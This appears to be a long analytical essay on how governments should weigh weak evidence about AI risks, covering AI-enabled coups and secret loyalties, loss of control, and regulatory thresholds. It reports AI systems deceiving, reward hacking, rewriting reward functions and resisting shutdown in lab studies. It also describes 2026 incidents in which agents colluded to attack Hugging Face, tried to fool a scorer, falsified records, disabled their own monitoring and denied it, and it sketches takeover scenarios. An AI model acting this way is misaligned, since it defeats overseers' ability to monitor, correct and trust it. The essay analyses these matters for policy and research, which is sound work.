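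Nobody has observed this happening to a whole society, so the argument relies on analogies. The usual analogy is to oil states, whose governments can live on oil revenue and don't have to bargain with taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil has helped dictatorships survive since about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remains one. Independent revenue may therefore be most dangerous where institutions are already weak. But even an oil-rich ruler needs soldiers and police, and AI might eventually replace some of them.

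The third step is the least certain. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are careful not to offend them, because they vote. A defender of the argument could answer that pensioners have working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, and that votes count only because officials, judges and soldiers enforce the result. If that is right, the danger depends on AI replacing the people who enforce the law, not just workers in general.

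The claim does well on the five-step check for untestable worst cases. It names a mechanism, and it implies earlier signs that governments could measure, such as a falling share of tax revenue from wages or a growing share of official decisions that no person reviews. If AI took over much of the economy and citizens still won as many disputes with their governments as before, that would be a good reason to worry less. The argument doesn't supply a probability, so any estimate of the risk, whether 5% or 50%, is mostly a judgement about the third step.

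### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote 190 to 0 to end martial law, and he lifted it within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly partly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

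Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar fear that AI could remove this safeguard. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), they describe three ways in which it might happen:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey one person and don't refuse illegal orders.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could train a model to serve them covertly. The model might then spread through the government and the army before anyone noticed.
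- **Exclusive access.** A few people might control systems that are far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

No one has tried to give an AI model a secret loyalty, but researchers have tested parts of the idea. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. In 2025 another Anthropic team trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four groups of researchers to find it. The three groups with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one without that access failed. It is therefore technically plausible that someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, and that auditors with enough access could detect it.

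Other parts of the claim have no such support. A plotter would still need physical force, and armies are far from able to hold a capital city without soldiers. Rivals would also have AI and might use it to uncover the plot. The evidence therefore shows that a coup of this kind has a coherent mechanism, but not that one is likely. It also suggests that the danger would rise when armed forces start giving AI systems jobs previously done by people who could refuse to do them.

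### How often democracies recover

Marina Nord and colleagues at the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that scores how democratic countries are, studied how often democratic decline is reversed. *When autocratization is reversed* (2025) reports 102 cases between 1900 and 2023 of what they call a *U-turn*, in which a country becomes less democratic and then soon reverses course. About 52% of all periods of decline ended this way, and 73% of those in the last thirty years. In 90% of the U-turns, democracy returned to its earlier level or a higher one.

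In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr reject the optimistic reading. They followed recent recoveries for longer and found that nearly 90% had faded within about five years. An earlier V-Dem study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues (2021) found that once a democracy starts to decline, only about one in five avoids breaking down.

These findings are compatible, since a country can lose its democracy, regain it and start losing it again. They show that democratic decline isn't permanent in the way extinction is, but that nobody should count on it reversing by itself. Decision-makers can treat it like other harms that take a long time to reverse and estimate how many years of bad government it would bring, allowing for relapses.

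These estimates apply to AI only if democracies can still recover in the same way. In 2023, V-Dem researchers looked at eight recoveries and found that common elements were mass protest, courts that resisted the executive, a united opposition, elections that removed the incumbent, and foreign support. Most of these depend on large numbers of people whose cooperation the government needs. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They thought defections by soldiers and police were an important reason.

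AI persuasion leaves nearly all of these means in place. It could make it harder to unite an opposition, but could also help one organise. Gradual disempowerment would weaken strikes and protests first, since they work by withdrawing labour, and might leave courts and elections formally intact. A successful AI-enabled coup could remove most of these means at once, because its leaders wouldn't depend on people who might defect. The historical recovery rate is therefore a fair guide for AI persuasion, but it is probably too optimistic for gradual disempowerment and much too optimistic for a coup.

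### Precautions that restrict parties, elections and speech

Governments have often acted early to protect democracy, and their record gives reason for caution, because a measure that silences opponents can do the damage it was meant to prevent. Steel's consistency test applies directly to such measures.

Courts in Europe let governments ban a party before it has done anything irreversible, but they require evidence. In 2003 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Turkey's ban on the Welfare Party, which had led a coalition government and, according to the Turkish courts, wanted to introduce religious law. The judges held that a state needn't wait until a party has seized power and begun to carry out its plans. There must be plausible evidence that the danger is sufficiently imminent, and the leaders' statements and acts must together give a clear picture of an undemocratic programme.

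Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dropped an older and looser test in 2017, when it refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party. It found that the party did want to abolish the democratic order. But it saw no specific and weighty signs that the party could succeed, since the party had fewer than 6,000 members and no seats in the national or state parliaments. The court requires a party to have some real potential to succeed before it can be banned, though the danger need not be imminent.

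Each court therefore requires both intention and capacity. The tests are demanding because a mistake would take a choice away from voters. Even a lawful ban may achieve little. By the time of the 2003 judgment, former members of the Welfare Party had founded a new party and won a national election.

On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election two days before the runoff, citing undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI. It had confirmed the first-round result four days earlier. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who had little support in the polls, had come first in that round with about 23% of the vote after declaring that he had spent nothing. Declassified intelligence files described a coordinated TikTok campaign involving about 25,000 accounts.

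Later evidence was mixed. Romanian journalists reported that the tax authority had traced one of the suspicious influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which was then in government and apparently hadn't meant to help Georgescu. In September 2025 prosecutors charged Georgescu with offences against the constitutional order and described a Russian influence operation, though charges do not establish guilt. Officials had barred him from the new election, held in May 2025. Another nationalist, George Simion, won 41% in its first round before losing the runoff to Nicușor Dan. So a large part of the electorate wanted a nationalist candidate even without Georgescu's TikTok campaign.

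A court needs to establish both that somebody broke the rules and that this changed the result to justify annulling an election. Suppose the judges are 80% sure there was an illegal campaign, and think there is a 40% chance that such a campaign decided who reached the runoff. The probability that the result was wrong is then 32%. If annulling a sound election is as bad as accepting a distorted one, that probability would have to be above 50% to justify annulment. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, wrote in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional cases and shouldn't rely on classified intelligence alone. If Romanian law had allowed it, postponing the runoff for a few weeks would have let investigators test the intelligence while the court could still either accept or annul the result.

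American judges have been more protective of speech. In 2024, California banned knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated content about candidates in the months around an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris, sued. Judge John Mendez suspended most of the law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes pose a real risk, but held that the law restricted too much protected speech and that the state had milder options, such as answering false claims publicly. He also blocked a second law, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because federal law shields platforms from such duties.

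A similar law in Minnesota survived an early challenge in 2025, but only because one challenger faced no real threat of prosecution and the other had waited too long to ask for an injunction. The appeals court didn't decide whether the law violated free speech.

The persuasion experiments support Mendez's caution more than California's urgency. Nobody has shown that a single deepfake can reliably decide an election. If one could, a narrow ban shortly before polling day might be worth the loss of some parody. But the official who decides what counts as deceptive may well belong to a party in the race.

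### Which measures the evidence supports for each claim

For election persuasion, the evidence supports measures that reveal what AI systems are doing. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could detect it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change. Governments can also require campaigns to disclose who pays for AI-generated ads, and punish lies about when and where to vote. These measures have few downsides, so they are reasonable even if AI persuasion changes few votes. A general ban on deceptive political content has much greater downsides and would prevent a harm that researchers haven't found on a large scale.

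Labels on AI-written messages may not protect voters from being persuaded, although they are popular with legislators. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that AI-written messages shifted views on policies by 9.74 points on average, and that telling readers an AI had written them made no significant difference. Labels still give voters information they may want.

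Publishing audits of chatbots for political bias could work better. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased, so the audits might reduce a manipulative chatbot's influence without restricting anyone's speech. Politicians could exploit the same effect by accusing an accurate chatbot of bias, so the auditors would have to be independent of both the companies and the government.

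The risk of gradual disempowerment is a reason to measure it and to preserve ways of reversing it. The evidence is too thin to justify banning AI from offices and factories, which would forfeit large benefits because of an argument whose third step is uncertain. But some remedies are cheap. A tax authority that hands its casework to AI could keep enough experienced staff to take the work back, and give citizens the right to appeal to an official who can overrule the system. Both measures preserve a capacity for human control that would be expensive to rebuild. Legislatures could also set a higher standard for replacing people with AI in courts, police forces and election offices than in ordinary administration, since recovery depends most on those institutions.

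The case for acting on weak evidence is strongest for AI-enabled coups, because the loss would be very large and the usual means of recovery might be gone. Suppose that a successful coup would be a loss of 1,000, and that independent audits of military and government AI would halve its probability at a loss of 1. The audits are worthwhile if the probability of a coup without them is above 0.2%. Banning all military use of AI might prevent the whole loss, but if it also gave up benefits worth 100, it would be justified only above 10%. At a probability of 2%, the audits have an expected net benefit of 9, and the ban has an expected net loss of 80. These numbers are invented, but the threshold for audits would be lower than the threshold for a ban under most plausible ones.

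Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend measures that sacrifice relatively little. They want AI systems in government to follow the law rather than an individual, companies to check their models for secret loyalties, and armies to buy from more than one supplier, so that no single person can direct enough AI systems to stage a coup. They also want legislatures to have the expertise to supervise all this. Such rules restrict people who already hold power, and preventing a president or chief executive from secretly commanding an army of AI systems takes away no right that democracy needs.

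The consistency test applies to these rules too. Anyone planning a coup would have an obvious reason to capture a single agency that could license, inspect and switch off every advanced AI system. Splitting those powers among the executive, the legislature and the courts would slow enforcement, but a plotter would then have to capture all three.

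## Applying the argument to loss of control over AI

Unlike a coup, loss of control over AI might happen without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, and others think it is implausible. Nobody has observed such a loss of control, so the case for precaution depends on theory and partial evidence.

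### Three degrees of lost control

People use the phrase for very different events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, distinguish three degrees:

- *Deviation*: an AI system causes some harm or inconvenience, and people contain it fairly easily.
- *Bounded loss of control*: the damage is great, but people can still contain it, perhaps at enormous cost.
- *Strict loss of control*: the harm is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

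A review of 130 works found 40 relevant scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in extinction. The review put the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion, based on a threshold that American officials have used for national-level events.

The scheme is meant to rank scenarios by both severity and persistence, but Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both. The scheme therefore can't separate a huge disaster that ends quickly from a smaller one that never ends, which is the distinction that someone arguing from irreversibility most needs.

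Only strict loss of control is irreversible in the full sense. A bounded loss can still include permanent harm. If rogue agents shut down a power grid for a week, engineers can restore the grid but not the patients who died. The case for preventing such an event rests mainly on its severity, as with any other industrial disaster. (A world in which people survived but could never regain control would also be irreversible. Stix and colleagues left that possibility out because it is so uncertain.)

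Legal definitions differ too. The European Union's Code of Practice covers people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that, by that standard, loss of control has arguably happened already. They mention a coding system that deleted a company's database after people had told it to change nothing. That was a deviation, and anyone who cites it as evidence of a coming extinction has to explain how one would lead to the other.

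### What laboratory studies have found

Bengio and colleagues describe the same "evidence dilemma" as Google DeepMind, and add that measures adopted too early may become entrenched even if they don't work. They think loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine control, tend to use that ability, and are in a setting that gives them the opportunity.

The International AI Safety Report judged in February 2026 that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. In laboratories, models that researchers had told to pursue a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But agents lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably get past the identity checks needed to rent computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, also calls current capabilities insufficient,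 but it cites the International AI Safety Report for this and so doesn't provide independent support.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the most careful review of the evidence. It lists eight properties that could help an AI system escape control and selects 19 studies that test for them. Three raters judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated each study "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient" on each question, and the majority decided the final rating.

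A single "insufficient" made a study's finding speculative. Two or more "reasonable" scores made it highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study found against the property. The rest were weakly plausible or weakly implausible. The raters then combined the studies of each property:

| Property | Studies | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: carrying out plans without help | 3 | Weakly plausible |
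| Goal misgeneralisation: learning a goal that fits the training but not the intention | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how people score the system | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
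| Situational awareness: knowing what it is and when people are testing it | 6 | Weakly implausible |

Uuk and colleagues sum this up by calling loss of control "weakly plausible". They stress that the term is a grade of the evidence, not a probability, so it can't replace *p* in the threshold rule.

The individual studies show why the grades are low. Carson Denison and colleagues studied reward hacking by training models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do, and further training didn't eliminate the behaviour. But it happened less than 1% of the time, after training that developers might never use. On self-replication, one team reported that models could copy themselves, while another found that models failed some of the tasks this requires.

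The grades depend on some debatable choices. Seven studies of deception received the same grade as one study of goal misgeneralisation, because several weak studies can't add up to a strong grade. All three raters agreed on only 60% of the scores, though they rarely differed by more than one level. Stricter scoring would leave deception as the only property still weakly plausible, while more generous scoring would make deception and agency highly plausible.

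Three of the paper's six authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which called for the 2023 pause. The six also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results. Both would tend to make the evidence look stronger, so the paper's modest verdict is fairly credible.

### Why better evidence may never come

No study scored "reasonable" on whether its result would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to meet that standard for the most dangerous properties. A fully realistic test of whether a model can escape and survive would have to let one escape. A government that demands that kind of confirmation before acting has in effect decided to wait until it is too late.

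Uuk and colleagues conclude that regulators should expect different kinds of evidence for different kinds of risk. That is reasonable for loss of control over AI because researchers can test many of the links separately. But it shouldn't excuse having no tested links, because anyone could then claim that the catastrophe they fear is too dangerous to study.

The evidence is also out of date by the time it appears. The review covers models released up to mid-2025, and its search for studies ended 14 months before publication. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would have quadrupled during those 14 months.

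Uuk and colleagues rate situational awareness weakly implausible, largely because of studies of older models. Bengio and colleagues, writing about newer ones, report that leading models had begun to show it reliably in experiments. Both judgements may have been fair for the models they covered.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published the researchers' findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

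Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was surprised by the scale. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some sacrificed their own tasks to help the group. Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

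OpenAI has since disclosed other cases. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents fill some of the gaps that Uuk and colleagues found. Nobody had designed the Hugging Face test to provoke deception or told the agents to cooperate, and the attack hit a real company, so the incident is much better evidence of reward hacking and deception than a staged scenario. It also revealed large-scale cooperation between separate agents, which isn't one of the eight properties. The containment failure matters most for this argument, because trials of a dangerous technology are useful only if people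 can contain them.

The incidents don't confirm that AI systems want power for its own sake, or that they could keep it. The agents were trying to get a good score. Nobody found them trying to survive permanently outside OpenAI, and people were able to stop and study them. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the attack looks like a serious deviation. Some readers of Cotra's essay asked why the test computers were connected to the internet at all. If OpenAI was simply careless, better isolation might prevent a repeat, but the researchers Axios cites doubt that better security controls alone will be enough.

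Cotra writes that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. This is an impression, not a measurement, and the rest of the way could be much harder because agents would have to hide from people for months and secure their own computing power.

Her other worry matters more to the decision to wait. The July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. More capable agents might hide better, so the next warning may be less clear. The usual case for waiting depends on evidence improving with time, but here it could get worse.

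### Is the prediction of doom unfalsifiable?

The best-known argument that AI will escape control is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that companies train AI systems without understanding the goals that result. They compare training to evolution, which favoured people who had children but also left them with a taste for ice cream. In their view, training will produce AI with strange goals, and once such a system is far more capable than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

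In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, replied that nothing could disprove Yudkowsky and Soares's view. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and don't demand to see a murderous superintelligence first. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares declare every new observation compatible with their view. Millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting. One could explain this by saying that the AI is hiding its motives, but the same reasoning would let one claim that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

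Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can shape a brain only indirectly, through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like raising a child, who usually adopts the values of the surrounding culture.

In a reply to the essay, LessWrong commenter S.K. pointed out that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people. A model with hostile goals would therefore gain nothing by trying. Suppose someone puts the chance that current training produces hidden hostile goals at 20%. If a hostile AI had a 50% chance of revealing itself by now, the absence of observed plots lowers the estimate to about 11%. If it would always wait until it could win, the estimate stays at 20%.

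This reply is logically sound, but if good behaviour isn't evidence of safety because a hostile AI would behave well too, people who fear AI can't get much evidence from its behaviour either way. They then have to rely on theory, or on looking inside the models.

*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, another response to Mechanize, accepts that the arguments for disaster are unfalsifiable and short of evidence, but says this doesn't make them wrong. Much depends on how likely someone already thought disaster was and how much they trust theory. It still expects developers to solve the problem through gradual improvement.

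Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that the rival forecast is equally hard to test. Every year in which nobody loses control of AI fits both "developers will keep fixing problems as they appear" and "disaster will come later". Only a catastrophe would refute the optimists, and by then nobody could use the result. Critics answer that a more confident forecast needs more support, so someone who is 99% sure of an extraordinary outcome should understand AI well enough to make some unusual predictions about earlier developments.

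That answer is a fair reply to near-certainty, but a much weaker reply to someone who puts the risk at 5%. A government can decide whether to take precautions without believing Yudkowsky, as long as it knows whether the probability is above the threshold for a particular measure. Optimists need evidence to show that it is not.

### Would there be only one try?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test safety methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work the first time on AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break between the two. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily, but it can't conquer the world. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through similar intermediate stages, giving people time to notice and correct problems, as happened with cars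 and planes.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown there will be a clean break. He suggests they may expect a jump in ability like the one from chimpanzees to people. He also doubts that a hostile AI would necessarily win, because other AI systems could monitor it and people could make it harder to steal models or misuse laboratories. But he thinks the uncertainty is also a reason for concern, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

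The optimists' argument requires gradual progress, but it also requires that people notice failures at the intermediate stages and that what they learn still applies to the next system. S.K. cites the scenario *AI 2027*, in which an intermediate model is misaligned and nobody notices until its successor turns against its developers. Even if progress is gradual, when each new generation has a 2% chance of a fatal flaw that nobody spots in time, the chance of at least one such flaw over ten generations is about 18%.

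The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence for each side. A system of intermediate ability misbehaved, and people found out and investigated, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But the investigators examined only one week of activity and discovered the falsified records only on their second-to-last day. They might have missed the records if their visit had been slightly shorter.

### The five-step check

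People who fear losing control of AI can describe, step by step, how it might happen. AI developers reward results, so a system may learn a goal that differs from what they intended. Keeping its options open and avoiding shutdown would help it achieve almost any goal. In a scenario Cotra describes, agents keep a hidden copy running inside an AI company, weaken the monitoring and recruit newer models, until they control the company's research and governments depend on their work. Each step could fail to happen, but this account is much more specific than a general worry that something could go wrong.

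Known facts don't rule the mechanism out. Physicists could point to old stars that had survived natural collisions for billions of years, but there is no similar natural evidence about superhuman AI. Uuk and colleagues mention a mathematical proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, for most reward functions, the best strategy is to keep many options open. The proof supports one link in the mechanism, but it is about ideal decision-makers, which real models may not resemble at all.

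Some of the expected early signs have appeared, including deception, cheating on tests and attempts to weaken monitoring. Others have not, such as an AI system that pays for its own computers or survives a determined attempt to shut it down. Parts of the book's fictional takeover also look wrong. In it, the developers of a superhuman AI do no real safety testing and face no meaningful rules. Kraus found this implausible, and leading companies now test their models and several governments have rules in place.

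Restraint could also do great harm. It might delay medicines, let a more careless developer take the lead or give an enforcement agency dangerous powers. The delay to medicines is the best supported of these harms, and it could lead to many deaths, but not to extinction. These possible harms therefore count against restraint, but they do not cancel the danger of AI.

The last step is to say in advance what would change one's mind, which both camps do badly. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told a journalist that his own chance of dying because of AI was 99.5%. If there is a 30% chance that the argument behind this estimate is sound, and the risk is 2% if it isn't, the overall risk is about 31%, which is far from certain but still very large.

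Cotra sets a better example by making a prediction that can be tested. At the end of August 2026, she predicted that within six months, leading agents would probably be able to establish a hidden operation inside an AI company. If careful tests in March 2027 show that agents are still far from being able to do this, she should lower her estimate. Barnett and colleagues could name a result that would raise theirs, such as agents continuing to falsify records after developers have tried to train them out of it.

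### Would the evidence satisfy a court?

International judges have held that, under environmental law, states can't disregard "plausible indications" of a risk. The laboratory studies and the Hugging Face attack together probably meet that standard, although the review's "weakly plausible" is a researcher's rating and not a legal finding. At most, a state would then have to investigate and take modest steps. No international court has applied this duty to AI.

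In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. Governments and lawyers still dispute the principle's legal status, so a court might reject the first claim. Even if the scholars are right, governments would still have to decide how to regulate, including whether to require reports or ban the technology.

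European judges would ask whether the risk has adequate scientific support or is only conjecture. The risk of AI agents deceiving their testers or breaking out of a test now has that support. The support for a risk of human extinction is indirect, so a regulator would do better to justify a rule by the dangers that researchers have documented.

On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

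A preliminary injunction would be hard to get under the federal *Winter* test, which requires plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm is likely before the trial ends. An executive who says that AI might destroy humanity has said only that the harm is possible at some point. California's state courts are more flexible and let a stronger showing of harm make up for a weaker legal case, or the reverse. But the plaintiffs would still need some prospect of winning, and private plaintiffs under the state's unfair competition law must normally show that they have already lost money or property.

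So the same evidence can oblige a government to investigate a danger and still be too weak for a judge to halt an industry. That is sensible if society gives up far more by prohibiting than by investigating, but it leaves the decision about a halt mainly to legislators.

### Four measures and their thresholds

Legislators need a probability, but the available estimates are rough. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Because the wording alone can double the estimate, it is too unstable to rely on heavily.

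The table uses invented numbers to show how the thresholds for different measures compare. The loss from losing control over AI is set at 10,000.

| Measure | Given up if people would have kept control | Average loss prevented if they would have lost it | Threshold probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and outside investigation | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Speed limit in all leading countries | 50 | 2,000 | 2.4% |
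| Pause in all leading countries | 100 | 1,500 | 6% |
| Worldwide ban | 3,000 | 9,000 | 25% |
| Pause in one country | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Ban in one country | 1,000 | 500 | 67% |

At a 5% probability, the speed limit has the highest expected net benefit. The worldwide ban overtakes it at about 30%. But if losing control is ten times as bad, because it would also deprive future generations of their lives, the ban overtakes the speed limit at about 3%, so it is already the best measure at 5%. People who agree about the evidence may therefore still disagree about a ban because they value the future differently.

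*Disclosure* is the easiest to justify. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI's permission. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Companies would have to protect their secrets and their models from theft, but would otherwise lose little. However, disclosure prevents harm only if somebody can act on what it reveals.

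A *speed limit* would let companies expand only as evidence of safety arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof supports such a cap only where the regulator can measure the technology's scale. For AI agents, a regulator could limit how many a company runs together until outside testers have confirmed that the company can keep them apart. It could also restrict what the agents may do. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the access and permissions its task requires. Such limits would preserve most of the benefits, but they would protect people much less if a dangerous ability suddenly appeared in a system that still complied with them.

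A *pause* stops companies from training more capable models for a time. How much people learn from it depends on how they use that time. Researchers could reproduce the 2026 incidents with existing models, test possible remedies and improve evaluations that have fallen behind the models. They could also use today's AI in this research, which makes a pause more productive than it would have been in 2023. However, they couldn't study properties that emerge only in stronger systems, and outsiders would learn very little if companies withheld access to their models. A law that imposes a pause should therefore also require companies to give outside researchers access.

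The main difficulty with a pause is that rivals may not join it. If the nearest foreign developer is three months behind, a six-month pause in one country would let that developer take the lead. If the developer is twice as likely as the current leader to lose control of its AI, the pause could increase the danger to everyone. The risk is smaller if followers depend on copying the leader, because they would then slow down too. A joint pause avoids the problem, provided each government can check that the others are complying.

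The proposed *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. These measures need different amounts of evidence. Outlawing superintelligence gives up nothing people have today, though it could give up a great deal later. If Reason is right that current systems already have the precursor traits, outlawing such systems would remove useful products immediately, and the evidence for doing so is much weaker.

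The ban would also apply only in the United States, so it would need a treaty to come close to the worldwide ban in the table. And a law with no way to permit superintelligence later would lose the value of learning. Legislators could keep most of the protection by prohibiting superintelligence until developers meet a safety standard set out in the law, and by reviewing that standard as research advances.

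In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority. This ban would target the development most likely to produce the sudden jump that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, and it would not affect most existing products. But companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, so lawmakers would have to specify how much of the work a person must still direct, and inspectors would need enough access to check.
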